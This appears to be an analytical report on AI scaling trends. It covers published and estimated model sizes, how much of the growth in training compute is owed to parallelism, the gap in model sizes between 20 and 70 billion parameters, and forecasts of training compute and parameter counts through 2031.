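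Published sizes have grown again since then:

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | About 200 billion | Outside estimate (Erdil) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | About 400 billion | Outside estimate (Erdil) |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | Published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | Published |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 4–7 trillion | Outside estimate (Nesov, and own calculation) |
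| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | Published |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | Several trillion | Outside estimate (Nesov) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Published |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Published |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | About 10 trillion | Outside estimate (Nesov) |

The largest published size in the table rose sevenfold in about two years, from Llama 3 405B to Kimi K3. Nearly all of that growth came from sparsity. Kimi K3 has a quarter as many active parameters as Llama 3 405B, so it needs less arithmetic per token even though it takes more memory.

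The estimates for the newest closed models are weaker than those for 2024 models. Nesov infers them mostly from how much compute the developer probably used and what model size would make best use of it, with one parameter in eight active. For GPT-4.5, this gives about 7 trillion parameters. But Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is about a third of what Nesov assumes, which would reduce the size to about 4 trillion (own calculation). Forecasters can't use such estimates as evidence that model size follows training compute, because Nesov assumes this in deriving them.

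Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Claude Opus 4.6. This is consistent with Nesov's separate estimate that Mythos 5 probably has at most twice as many active parameters. Nesov bases the estimate on pretraining compute, which was probably at most four times that of Claude Opus 4, and on the rule that the best number of active parameters grows with the square root of compute. The price of input tokens is weak evidence about total parameters, though, because inactive experts add almost no arithmetic. Erdil's method of working backwards from price is therefore less informative for sparser models.

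GPT-4.5 illustrates how releasing a large model before the right hardware is available can limit its speed. If it had 7 trillion parameters, OpenAI would have needed a pipeline of five 8-chip B200 servers to run it, and it would have generated at most 44 tokens per second even with the threefold gain. Nesov notes that if it ran faster than that before OpenAI had enough 72-chip racks, it was probably smaller.

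In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Nobody outside the companies can judge the first forecast with confidence. Among the open-weight models in the table, only Kimi K3 exceeds GPT-4's estimated size, but most estimates for large closed models from 2025 and 2026 are well above it.

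The hardware could serve larger models than these. At 4 bits per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model fits in the half of a single GB200 rack's memory set aside for weights, and Kimi K3 would take up about a fifth of that half (own calculation). For developers with enough of these racks, training compute and the price customers will pay now limit model size more than the 80-token bound does.

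## Judging how much past growth is owed to parallelism

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. The rising number of chips in each run accounts for roughly 40% of that growth. Those chips could work together only because engineers had found ways to split the training across them, so parallelism arguably deserves some of the credit. How much it deserves depends mostly on what one assumes would have happened without it.

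### Chips, time and speed

Epoch AI broke the growth in training compute down into the number of chips, how long they run and how fast each one is. It analyzed 63 models published since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, excluding models fine-tuned from earlier ones. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity over time, which gives a constant yearly growth factor. It then repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the estimated growth factors varied.

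| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per run | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| All three multiplied, for models with all three figures | 4.27 | 3.58–4.93 | |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | |

Growth factors multiply, so their shares have to come from logarithms. For chips, the share is

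log 1.69 / (log 1.69 + log 1.53 + log 1.41) ≈ 41%

The three rates multiply to only 3.6x a year. Many models lack one of the figures, so Epoch AI had to fit each trend line to a somewhat different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product closely matches the direct estimate.

The breakdown doesn't change much with the choice of models. Chips matter a bit more among the five largest models at any time, where Epoch AI puts their share at 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6 a year. (Chip speed here includes changes of number format. Epoch AI used each chip's peak for the format in which the model was trained, so moving from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic shows up as a faster chip.)

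*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, with chip numbers and performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold. Multiplying Epoch AI's growth rates for the number and speed of chips in training runs gives a similar figure, 2.4-fold a year (own calculation). A separate Epoch AI analysis of 38 large language models found that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, slightly slower than the rate in the table.

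Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It lists the same three sources of growth: more chips in parallel, longer training and better chips. None of these breakdowns lists parallelism as a separate source.

### The small trend in utilisation

Better splitting leaves chips waiting less, so a separate contribution from parallelism would most obviously show up in utilisation. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models it studied, and among them utilisation rose 1.1-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2). That would account for 7% of the growth in compute, with an interval from zero to 12%. Epoch AI left utilisation out of its main result because the data were poor and the effect was small.

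That was a sensible choice, and the upward trend in utilisation may already have ended. In the figures collected earlier, utilisation rose from about 24% for Megatron-LM in 2019 to about 40% for Llama 3 in 2024, or 1.11-fold a year. But nearly all of the rise had happened by 2021 (own calculation), so a line fitted to the whole period would slope upwards even if utilisation has not improved since then.

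Utilisation is also an imperfect measure of how well a model is split across chips. It fell when Fernandez and colleagues moved the same job to newer chips, because arithmetic had sped up more than the links between chips. On both generations, the layouts with some model parallelism beat data parallelism alone, as they did in further tests on the older V100. So utilisation could stay flat while splitting improved, if the improvement only offset the slower growth in link speed. Better software for the arithmetic on each chip, meanwhile, raises utilisation even if parallelism hasn't improved.

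### Why a separate parallelism term counts chips twice

Four premises support the case against adding a further factor for progress in parallelism to a forecast that uses the measured growth in the number of chips, training time and chip speed.

1. Training compute equals chips × peak speed × utilisation × time. This is true by definition.
2. Anything that changes the total must therefore change at least one of the four.
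3. Better splitting does not raise a chip's peak speed, and it is not what makes runs longer. It can raise utilisation, and it can make it worthwhile to put more chips into one run.
4. The historical chip counts already include every chip that joined a run, whatever made it worthwhile.

Parallelism can therefore add only a change in utilisation to the other three factors. Any larger term for it counts some of the chips twice. If a forecaster guessed that parallelism contributes 1.3-fold growth a year and multiplied this by a measured trend of 4.17-fold a year, the forecast would grow 5.4-fold a year and be 3.7 times too high after five years (own calculations on an assumed rate).

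Only the third premise is open to much dispute. Spare servers and quick recovery from failures help a large cluster run for months, so some of the engineering behind large clusters could also have lengthened training runs. That would shift some credit from one measured factor to another, but the trend already includes training time, so this is no reason to add another term.

The identity also measures operations rather than learning, so it includes every operation chips perform on a batch above the critical size, even though those operations improve the model less. If developers used such batches in the past, parallelism contributed less to the models' capabilities than to their training compute.

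### Chips that would have stood idle

A defender of parallelism can accept all this and still object that it settles only how the growth is labelled. Nobody buys 16,384 chips for one training run if most of them will sit idle. On this view, the techniques caused part of the growth in chip count, even though that growth isn't counted under parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take a similar view when introducing their work on data movement, crediting GPipe, ZeRO, Megatron and similar systems with enabling the past decade's rapid scaling.

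OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually called "AI and Compute", is the best-known account of this history. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, and it attributed the growth largely to an increase in the number of chips that could work together.

| Period | Chips in the larger runs | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
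| Before 2012 | | Researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning |
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs | Few groups had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs |
| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs | Data parallelism had diminishing returns, so larger runs had limited value |
| 2016–2017 | Up to hundreds of GPUs, or Google's TPUs | Huge batches, searches over many designs, self-play and faster links allowed more parallelism |

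OpenAI concluded that growth came mainly from new methods for running more chips in parallel and a willingness to pay for them. It did not try to estimate how much each contributed. By its ranges, the typical compute of these runs rose 100-fold between 2012–2014 and 2014–2016, while the number of chips rose 10- to 12-fold and their speed 5-fold. The increase in the number of chips therefore accounts for roughly 50–55% of the growth (own calculation), a little more than in Epoch AI's later data.

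There are reasons to be careful with the 2018 account. Where OpenAI couldn't count a model's operations directly, it usually assumed 33% utilisation for GPUs, so those estimates can't show whether utilisation changed. The tenfold yearly growth it reported was also unusually fast. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or grown fourfold a year, compared with OpenAI's doubling every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero, the endpoint in OpenAI's title, used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI leaves it out of its preferred trend because it and one related system are enough to distort the trend line.

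The parallelism of 2016–2017 also differed in kind from the splitting used for language models. One of OpenAI's examples, a search for good network designs, used 800 GPUs for 28 days to train 12,800 separate small networks, which hardly need to communicate. Rahman's count of cluster sizes begins with this run and rises a little over 20-fold by 2024. Google's 2016 translation system, which was one model, used 96 GPUs, according to OpenAI. From that system to Llama 3, the number of chips training a single model grew about 170-fold (own calculation). The need for splitting thus grew much faster than the 20-fold increase in cluster size suggests.

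Other evidence shows that a shortage of chips did not keep early runs small. In January 2019, the Summit supercomputer had 27,648 V100 chips, according to Pilz and colleagues. Nvidia trained Megatron-LM that year on 512 V100s, and Meta trained Llama 3 five years later on fewer chips than Summit had, though much faster ones. Machines like Summit mainly served scientific research. To use one in 2019, a language-model team would have needed access, software to split a model across it, and some reason to believe that such a large model would be worth the effort. Summit's existence doesn't show which of these was scarcest.

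The timing is more informative. GPipe, Megatron-LM and ZeRO all appeared in 2019. If such techniques added their own growth on top of spending and hardware, training compute should have grown faster from about that time. Instead, Epoch AI finds strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, although the date of the break is uncertain by a year or more. Growth may well have slowed even more without these techniques, but in that case parallelism prevented a further slowdown rather than adding growth of its own.

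### How the share changes with the counterfactual

Six years of growth at Epoch AI's three rates can show how much the answer depends on the choice of comparison. Over that period, the number of chips grows 23-fold and compute grows about 2,300-fold. If the last run uses 16,384 chips, the most Llama 3 used, the first used about 700. The question is how much compute the last run would have lost without some or all of its parallelism.

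| What is different (own calculations, on assumed figures) | Compute lost | Share of six years' growth |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation never rises by 1.1-fold a year | 1.8-fold | 7% |
| Developers buy the same chips but use a poor layout | 2.4-fold | 11% |
| Developers have only sharded data parallelism | 10-fold | 29% |
| Runs stay at 700 chips | 23-fold | 41% |
| Every run has to use a single chip | 16,384-fold | 125% |

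The poor layout is the better version of the stretched layout worked out earlier for a trillion-parameter model, which took 20 seconds per step instead of 8.4. The sharding row is based on the earlier requirement of about 20,000 tokens per chip per step. K2-Horizon's batch of 33.6 million tokens can therefore keep about 1,700 chips busy, and any more would wait for parameters to arrive.

The method fails in the last row. A share of 125% means that a developer with one fast chip in 2024 would have had less compute than a developer with 700 slow chips in 2018. The earlier run also depended on parallelism, so removing parallelism entirely from the later run subtracts more than the total growth.

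The 41% attributed to parallelism can also be attributed to higher spending, because runs would have stayed at about 700 chips if budgets had never risen. Both attributions are correct, since the extra chips required both parallelism and money. The two shares can't be added, and dividing the 41% equally would be a convention that no evidence supports.

Research on better algorithms has a similar problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some innovations save more compute the larger the model is. Measured progress therefore depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison, and can appear to be anything from zero to unbounded. Parallelism is an extreme example, because it does nothing for a model that trains comfortably on one chip, but a model like Llama 3 405B could not have been trained without it.

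When compute growth is divided among its sources, parallelism's separate contribution is its effect on utilisation, probably between nothing and a tenth of the growth. But most of the growth in the number of chips also depended on parallelism, and no single percentage describes that. A forecaster who quotes a percentage should say which row of the table it belongs to.

### The break in model size in 2018

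The effect of parallelism should be easier to see in model size than in training compute. A model that doesn't fit in a chip's memory can't be trained at all without splitting or offloading, whereas slow splitting only wastes chip time.

Villalobos and colleagues collected the sizes of 238 notable machine learning models from the 1950s to 2022. A model counted as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, was recognised as historically important, set a record on a benchmark, or was used in an important product. They measured growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

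| Models | Number | Growth in orders of magnitude per year | The same as a yearly factor (own calculation) | Variation explained by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 62% |
| 2018–2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 8 | 31% |
| 2018–2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 3 | 25% |
| 2018–2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | About 0 | 1 | 0% |

Parallelism is unlikely to have started the jump from 0.1 to 0.9. The jump began in mid-2018, before the best-known tools for splitting models appeared. Models were also still small. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters that year, and a 32 GB chip can hold about 2 billion during training, so models could have grown more than tenfold before anyone had to split one.

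Villalobos and colleagues suggest that researchers' shift to language models was another cause. Language models have many parameters for the compute they use, and they led the growth after 2018. Vision models grew more moderately, even though their developers could use the same chips and software. Epoch AI's data support this explanation, showing that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024. Epoch AI thinks these models started low and were catching up with the rest of the field, since growth among the largest ones slowed to about fivefold a year from mid-2020.

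Splitting became necessary later in the climb. Between GPT-1 in 2018 and Google's PaLM in 2022, the largest dense language models grew by 3.7 orders of magnitude:

| Stage of growth (own calculations) | Orders of magnitude | What training at this size requires |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million to 2 billion parameters | 1.2 | One 32 GB chip |
| 2 billion to 20 billion | 1.0 | Splitting or sharding within one server |
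| 20 billion to 540 billion | 1.4 | Splitting or sharding across servers |

Ignoring offloading, about two-thirds of this growth would have been impossible if every model had to fit on one chip. This estimate is firmer than any of the compute shares because memory sets a real limit. But it covers only what parallelism made possible, and developers chose to build larger models because of scaling laws, money and GPT-3's success.

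The flat line for the largest models is weaker evidence than it may seem. It rests on 27 models, and its interval runs from −0.4 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, so sizes could have been falling by 60% a year or rising by nearly as much (own calculation). Keeping only models above 70 billion parameters also flattens the line, because it removes the smaller early models that would have shown growth. Villalobos and colleagues warn that dividing so few models by both date and size risks overfitting. GPT-4 came after their data end, and the outside estimate of its size implies growth of about 0.36 orders of magnitude a year from GPT-3 (own calculation), slower than 0.9 but well above zero.

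### How sparse models bend the line

Mixing sparse and dense models explains part of the flatness and part of the apparent fall in size among the largest language models. Google's GShard and Switch, two early sparse models with very high parameter counts, raise the start of the trend line, so sizes appear to decline with the dense models that followed. When Villalobos and colleagues removed these two models, the trend for large language models became completely flat.

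The same mixture can produce growth as easily as decline. Epoch AI lists the total and active parameters of open models:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.8e25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.4e24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3e24 FLOP (own calculation) |

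Over this one year, total parameters rose 2.5-fold while active parameters and compute both fell about 13-fold (own calculations). The apparent trend in model size therefore depends on which parameters are counted, so a forecaster needs to fit dense and sparse models separately or pick the count that suits the question.

Even among dense models, training compute can grow while model size stays the same. Llama 3 70B took nearly ten times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, released nine months earlier with the same number of parameters. Erdil cites these models as an example of developers training a model for longer so that it stays cheap to serve. The size stayed the same for reasons unrelated to how well Meta could split a model across chips.

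### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

If the difficulty of splitting a model affects what developers build, the effect should be visible near the sizes where a harder method becomes necessary. Villalobos and colleagues found a possible sign of this in notable models from 2020 to 2022, which were plentiful below 20 billion parameters and fairly common above 70 billion, but almost absent in between. Derek Jones had noticed this "parameter gap" in 2021 and attributed it to computing infrastructure.

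To test whether chance could explain the gap, they modelled the logarithm of model size as a straight line over time plus normally distributed noise, and fitted the slope and the noise to the data. They then simulated 238 models with the same dates as the real ones and measured the widest empty range of sizes between two groups of at least ten models. They repeated this 10,000 times and estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000.

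That figure overstates the evidence. 10,000 simulations are too few to measure a probability of 1 in 100,000 directly, so it must have been extrapolated. The test also assumes a single steady trend, although the same paper reports a sharp break in 2018. Running the test on only the 71 language models, where the gap is, raised the probability to 2%. That is still suggestive, but only 12 of those models lie above the gap.

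The explanation based on parallelism starts from the limit of 20 billion or so parameters that one server can train. Beyond it, engineers must either offload or split the model between servers, which takes a lot of new code and expertise. This effort is fixed, so it is more worthwhile for a model with 200 billion parameters than for one with 25 billion. If this is right, we would expect developers to either stop just short of the limit or go far beyond it.

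Some details fit this explanation. Google trained a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, and the Korean company Naver trained a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA. Both sizes fall in the gap, but the dataset omits these models because it includes only the largest model from each paper. The teams had already done the engineering for their bigger models, so training a mid-sized one took little extra work.

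Other details fit badly:

- Villalobos and colleagues corresponded with people who build large models, and none of them named the training threshold as a major factor in choosing a size.
- The threshold depends on servers with eight or sixteen GPUs. Five of the 14 models listed above the gap ran on Google's TPUs, which Google connects in much larger groups, yet Google's main models skipped the gap too.
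- Teams on both sides used similar numbers of chips. Google used 1,024 TPUs for LaMDA, which is above the gap, and also for BigSSL, a speech model below it. EleutherAI, a research collective, trained its 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 96 GPUs, so it was already running a job across many servers.

Villalobos and colleagues considered several rival explanations for the gap in model sizes. Jones suggested that specially built machines become more worthwhile than rented ones above about 50 billion parameters, but most models on both sides of the gap ran on chip types that anyone could rent. Unequal access to compute might keep academic groups below the gap, but it can't explain why the richest companies also avoided sizes within it.

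Some direct evidence supports a threshold in serving. EleutherAI gave as one reason for stopping at 20 billion parameters that a single GPU could hold a model of that size for generating text, but not one of 40 billion. But Meta released its 175-billion-parameter OPT to widen access to large models, even though running it took 16 GPUs. Villalobos and colleagues also think that splitting a model is easier for serving than for training, because in serving data flows only forwards through the layers.

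They found most support for an explanation that has little to do with hardware. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model. Anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text expected to need a model at least as large, and researchers with other aims had no reason to build one close to that size. Most models above the gap did set records for generating English or Chinese, while those below it tended to introduce new methods or serve other languages and tasks. However, earlier jumps in size left no gap, which weakens this explanation. Word2Vec, in the 2010s, was also about ten times larger than previous language models, but models of intermediate sizes soon followed.

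### What filled the gap

Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and it did. Their summary came out on 5 July 2022. A day later came NLLB, a sparse translation model with 55 billion total parameters. Epoch AI's table of open models contains many more:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Memory for weights at 2 bytes each (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
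| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 130 GB |
| Falcon-40B | March 2023 | 40 billion | 80 GB |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 34 billion | 68 GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B (sparse) | December 2023 | 47 billion | 94 GB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 66 GB |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | December 2024 | 32 billion | 64 GB |

The hardware threshold had not moved when the first of these models, LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, arrived. At 16 bytes per parameter, training takes about 1,040 GB of memory for LLaMA-65B and 640 GB for Falcon-40B, while a server of eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB and needs some of it for activations (own calculations). Both models therefore had to be spread over more than one server, as they would have been in 2021. If the threshold alone had caused the gap, it should have lasted until servers had more memory.

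Labs had less reason to want a huge model after Chinchilla beat Gopher in 2022, which showed that a mid-sized model with enough data could compete at the top. That fits the explanation based on GPT-3's rivals. The parallelism explanation is still possible, because public software for splitting models had also improved, which would have reduced the upfront work at about the same time. The data are consistent with both explanations, but they show that any barrier at 20 billion parameters was low enough for several teams to cross within a year once they had a reason to.

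Serving may have influenced model size more visibly than training. Three of the six models in the table have 32–34 billion parameters, close to the most that a single 80 GB chip can hold at 2 bytes per parameter while leaving some room for the cache. Six models are too few to prove anything, but the pattern matches what EleutherAI said about its choice of 20 billion parameters, when its chips had 40 GB.

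## Extrapolating model size and training compute

Better splitting has no growth rate of its own, so a forecaster can leave it out of the extrapolation and bring it back at the end as a set of limits. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the quantity, such as the compute of the year's largest training run.
2. Fix a starting point, and note which parts of it are measurements and which are guesses.
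3. Project the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the training time separately, because they run into limits at different times.
4. Keep utilisation near its present level.
5. Convert compute into parameters, with stated assumptions about sparsity and data.
6. Check the result against every ceiling, for serving as well as training.

### The quantity and the starting point

The largest training run in the world can use much more compute than the run behind a company's best-known model. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stages after pre-training, with a smaller model. A forecaster who expected each OpenAI flagship to use more compute than the last would have been wrong that year, although xAI's Grok 4 set a new record for training compute.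 A company's total compute is larger than the compute used for any one of its training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies use a lot of their compute for experiments with training recipes.

The example here forecasts the pre-training compute of the largest run each year. For 2026, Nesov estimates 1.3e27 FLOP. The same derivation appears in the discussion under *My picture of the present in AI*, and it starts from electricity. Each leading company had 1–2 gigawatts (GW) of computing in late 2025 and could give about 0.3 GW to one run. That powers roughly 200,000 H100 chips or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, and either set has a peak of about 4e20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Three months at 40% utilisation gives

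4e20 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 seconds ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP.

No developer has confirmed this figure. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5e26 FLOP. At 4.5-fold growth per year, the largest run would reach 1.5e27 FLOP nine months later (own calculation), so the estimate is consistent with the trend.

The weakest part of this estimate is the assumed utilisation. DeepSeek-V3's training reached only 17% of the 8-bit peak, and Nvidia's 2026 speed test reached 21% if it used 8-bit arithmetic. At 20% utilisation, the 2026 figure falls to about 6.5e26 FLOP, which delays every later date on the trend by five or six months (own calculations).

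Runs from later in 2026 may have been larger. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots OpenAI's figures for how well its base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models' loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then scaled it up in several steps while also applying two years of research. That is plausible, but we can't infer how much compute a run used from loss alone, because better data and algorithms also lower loss.

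The largest known data centre gives a rough upper bound on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that this data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Using all of it for 90 days at 40% of peak 8-bit throughput would give 9e27 FLOP, seven times the starting estimate (own calculation).

### Growth rates for chips and spending

Published growth rates for training compute differ mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's headline figure for notable models since 2010 is 4.4-fold a year, while the regression behind it gives 4.7-fold. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) instead multiplies growth in spending by growth in computation per dollar, leaving out the effect of longer training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* tracks company spending and the size of data centres.

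| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models since 2010 | 4.4–4.7 |
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5 (90% interval 4–6) |
| Spending (2.6) × computation per dollar (1.35), by Redwood Research | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's compute spending (3) × chip performance per dollar (1.49) | 4.5 (own calculation) |
| Anthropic's compute spending (4) × chip performance per dollar (1.49) | 6 (own calculation) |
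| Capacity of the largest single data centre since August 2024 | 3.3 (own calculation from a seven-month doubling) |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5 |

Growth of 4.5-fold a year is a fair round number for the recent past. The choice of rate matters more over longer periods. Starting from 1.3e27 FLOP, five years of growth gives 7e29 FLOP at 3.5-fold a year and 1e31 FLOP at 6-fold (own calculations). The two company rates include the compute used to serve customers, so they may overstate the growth of training runs.

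The last row is the most useful warning, because one company's compute can grow faster than the world's only while its share rises. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so its share had room to rise. But if its compute grew 4.5-fold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, OpenAI would be using all of the world's AI compute by the middle of 2029 (own calculation).

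### How long a run can usefully last

Training runs have also become longer, and this source of growth has an economic limit. Suppose a developer has to finish by a certain date and chooses when to start. Starting a month earlier adds a month of computation, but commits the developer to older chips and older algorithms. If r is the rate at which chips and algorithms improve together, then

useful training ∝ length × e^(−r × length)

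For a training run that must end on a fixed date, effective compute is greatest when the run's length equals 1/r, where r is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold. Therefore r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, and 1/r is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (own derivation, matching Epoch AI's median). The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

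Epoch AI expects run length, which is growing 1.4-fold a year, to reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The later part of that range now looks more likely. According to gw, outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months. Starting from three months, run length would reach 8.6 months in 2029 at the same growth rate, which would multiply compute by 2.9, a one-time gain equal to about eight months of growth at the 4.5-fold rate (own calculations).

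Faster research would shorten the best length for a training run, as Redwood Research also points out. If AI systems sped up algorithmic progress to 10-fold a year, the formula would give a best length of 4.6 months (own calculation).

### How little utilisation can add

Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so its possible contribution is easy to work out:

months of growth gained = 12 × ln(new utilisation / old utilisation) / ln(4.5)

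Raising utilization from 40% to 60% would gain the equivalent of 3.2 months of growth in training compute, and raising it to 100% would gain 7.3 months. If a forecaster instead starts from 20% of the 8-bit peak, a perfect system would still gain only about 13 months (own calculations).

The same cap on utilisation applies if AI systems do the engineering. They might find better layouts, write faster software for each chip and recover from failures sooner, but none of this can make a chip exceed its peak speed. They could also develop better algorithms, which would get more capability from the same compute, and methods that allow larger batches or shallower models, which would raise the ceilings on training. A forecaster should count the first effect as algorithmic progress and the second as higher ceilings, and keep utilisation capped.

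Switching to a less precise number format raises peak speed, so it counts as part of the growth in chip speed, but each switch helps only once. Nesov's estimates already assume 8-bit training, which leaves perhaps one more doubling from 4-bit arithmetic on the Blackwell and Rubin chips.

### Three paths from 2026 to 2031

The first path applies 4.5-fold growth. The second applies Epoch AI's historical growth rates for chip numbers (1.69-fold) and chip speed (1.41-fold), and assumes that run length grows 1.4-fold a year from three months until it reaches 8.6 months. The third is Nesov's estimate, based on the expected build-out of data centres.

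| Year | Trend (own calculation) | Separate factors (own calculation) | Nesov's build-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3e27 | 1.3e27 | 1.3e27 |
| 2027 | 5.9e27 | 4.3e27 | 6e27 |
| 2028 | 2.6e28 | 1.4e28 | 2e28 |
| 2029 | 1.2e29 | 4.8e28 | 8e28 |
| 2030 | 5.3e29 | 1.2e29 | 1e29 |
| 2031 | 2.4e30 | 2.9e29 | 2.2e29 |

Nesov keeps every run at three months and 40% utilisation, so all the growth comes from electricity and better chips:

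| Year | Power for the run | Chips | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | H100 or Trainium 2 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | Blackwell or Trainium 2 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | Blackwell | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | Rubin | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | 7 GW | Rubin | 26 trillion | 790 trillion |
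| 2031 | 11 GW | Feynman, the generation after Rubin | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The three paths agree to within a factor of two in 2028, when companies can still increase training compute by giving much more power to one run. In Nesov's path, that power rises tenfold between 2026 and 2028. Meta's planned Hyperion site offers an independent check. Epoch AI expects it to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A 90-day run on the whole site, at 40% of peak 8-bit throughput, would deliver 2.3e28 FLOP (own calculation).

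The trend requires 91 times as much compute in 2031 as in 2028. Nesov's path provides only 11 times as much, with power growing by a factor of 3.7 and compute per watt by a factor of about 3 (own calculations). Reaching 2.4e30 FLOP in three months would take about 120 GW of Nesov's 2031 chips. Extending the run to 8.6 months lowers this to 42 GW (own calculations), which is still about as much as Nesov expects a leading company to have in 2030 for research, training and serving combined.

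The second path ends close to Nesov's, partly by coincidence, because its longer runs offset its smaller number of chips. If Nesov's 2031 run lasted 8.6 months, it would reach 6e29 FLOP (own calculation). For 2031, about 3e29 FLOP is a better central forecast than the trend's 2.4e30. The trend remains possible, but a forecaster who uses it should be able to explain where the electricity would come from.

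### From compute to parameters

The same 2e28 FLOP can train models of very different sizes. If one parameter in eight is active, the best ratio is 120 tokens per active parameter, and data is plentiful, the model has √(2e28 / (6 × 120)) = 5.3 trillion active parameters and 42 trillion in total (own calculation).

Nesov's assumptions for 2028 are different. One parameter in 30 is active, which raises the best ratio to 240 tokens per active parameter, and only 200 trillion unique tokens exist. The steps are:

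1. With unlimited data, the model would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on about 900 trillion tokens.
2. That is 4.5 times the available data.
3. Nesov splits the shortfall equally. The model becomes √4.5 = 2.1 times larger and reads the data 2.1 times.
4. This gives 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total.

| Compute | One in 8 active, plentiful data (own calculations): active / total | One in 30 active, 200 trillion unique tokens: active / total | Ratio of totals (own calculation) |
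|---|---|---|---|
| 2e28 (Nesov, 2028) | 5.3 / 42 trillion | 7.9 / 240 trillion | 6 |
| 2.6e28 (trend, 2028) | 6.0 / 48 trillion | 9.6 / 290 trillion (own calculation) | 6 |
| 2.2e29 (Nesov, 2031) | 17 / 140 trillion | 48 / 1,400 trillion | 10 |
| 2.4e30 (trend, 2031) | 58 / 460 trillion | 290 / 8,600 trillion (own calculation) | 19 |

The totals diverge with scale because the data shortage worsens. Under the equal-split rule, active parameters grow as compute to the power 0.75 instead of 0.5 (own calculation). Nesov has little evidence for that rule and considers it plausible for up to four or five passes through the data, but the last row requires seven.

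Nesov's total parameter count also jumps eightfold between 2027 and 2028, while compute rises only about threefold. Most of the jump comes from changing the assumed share of active parameters from one in eight to one in 30 in the year when larger serving racks were due.

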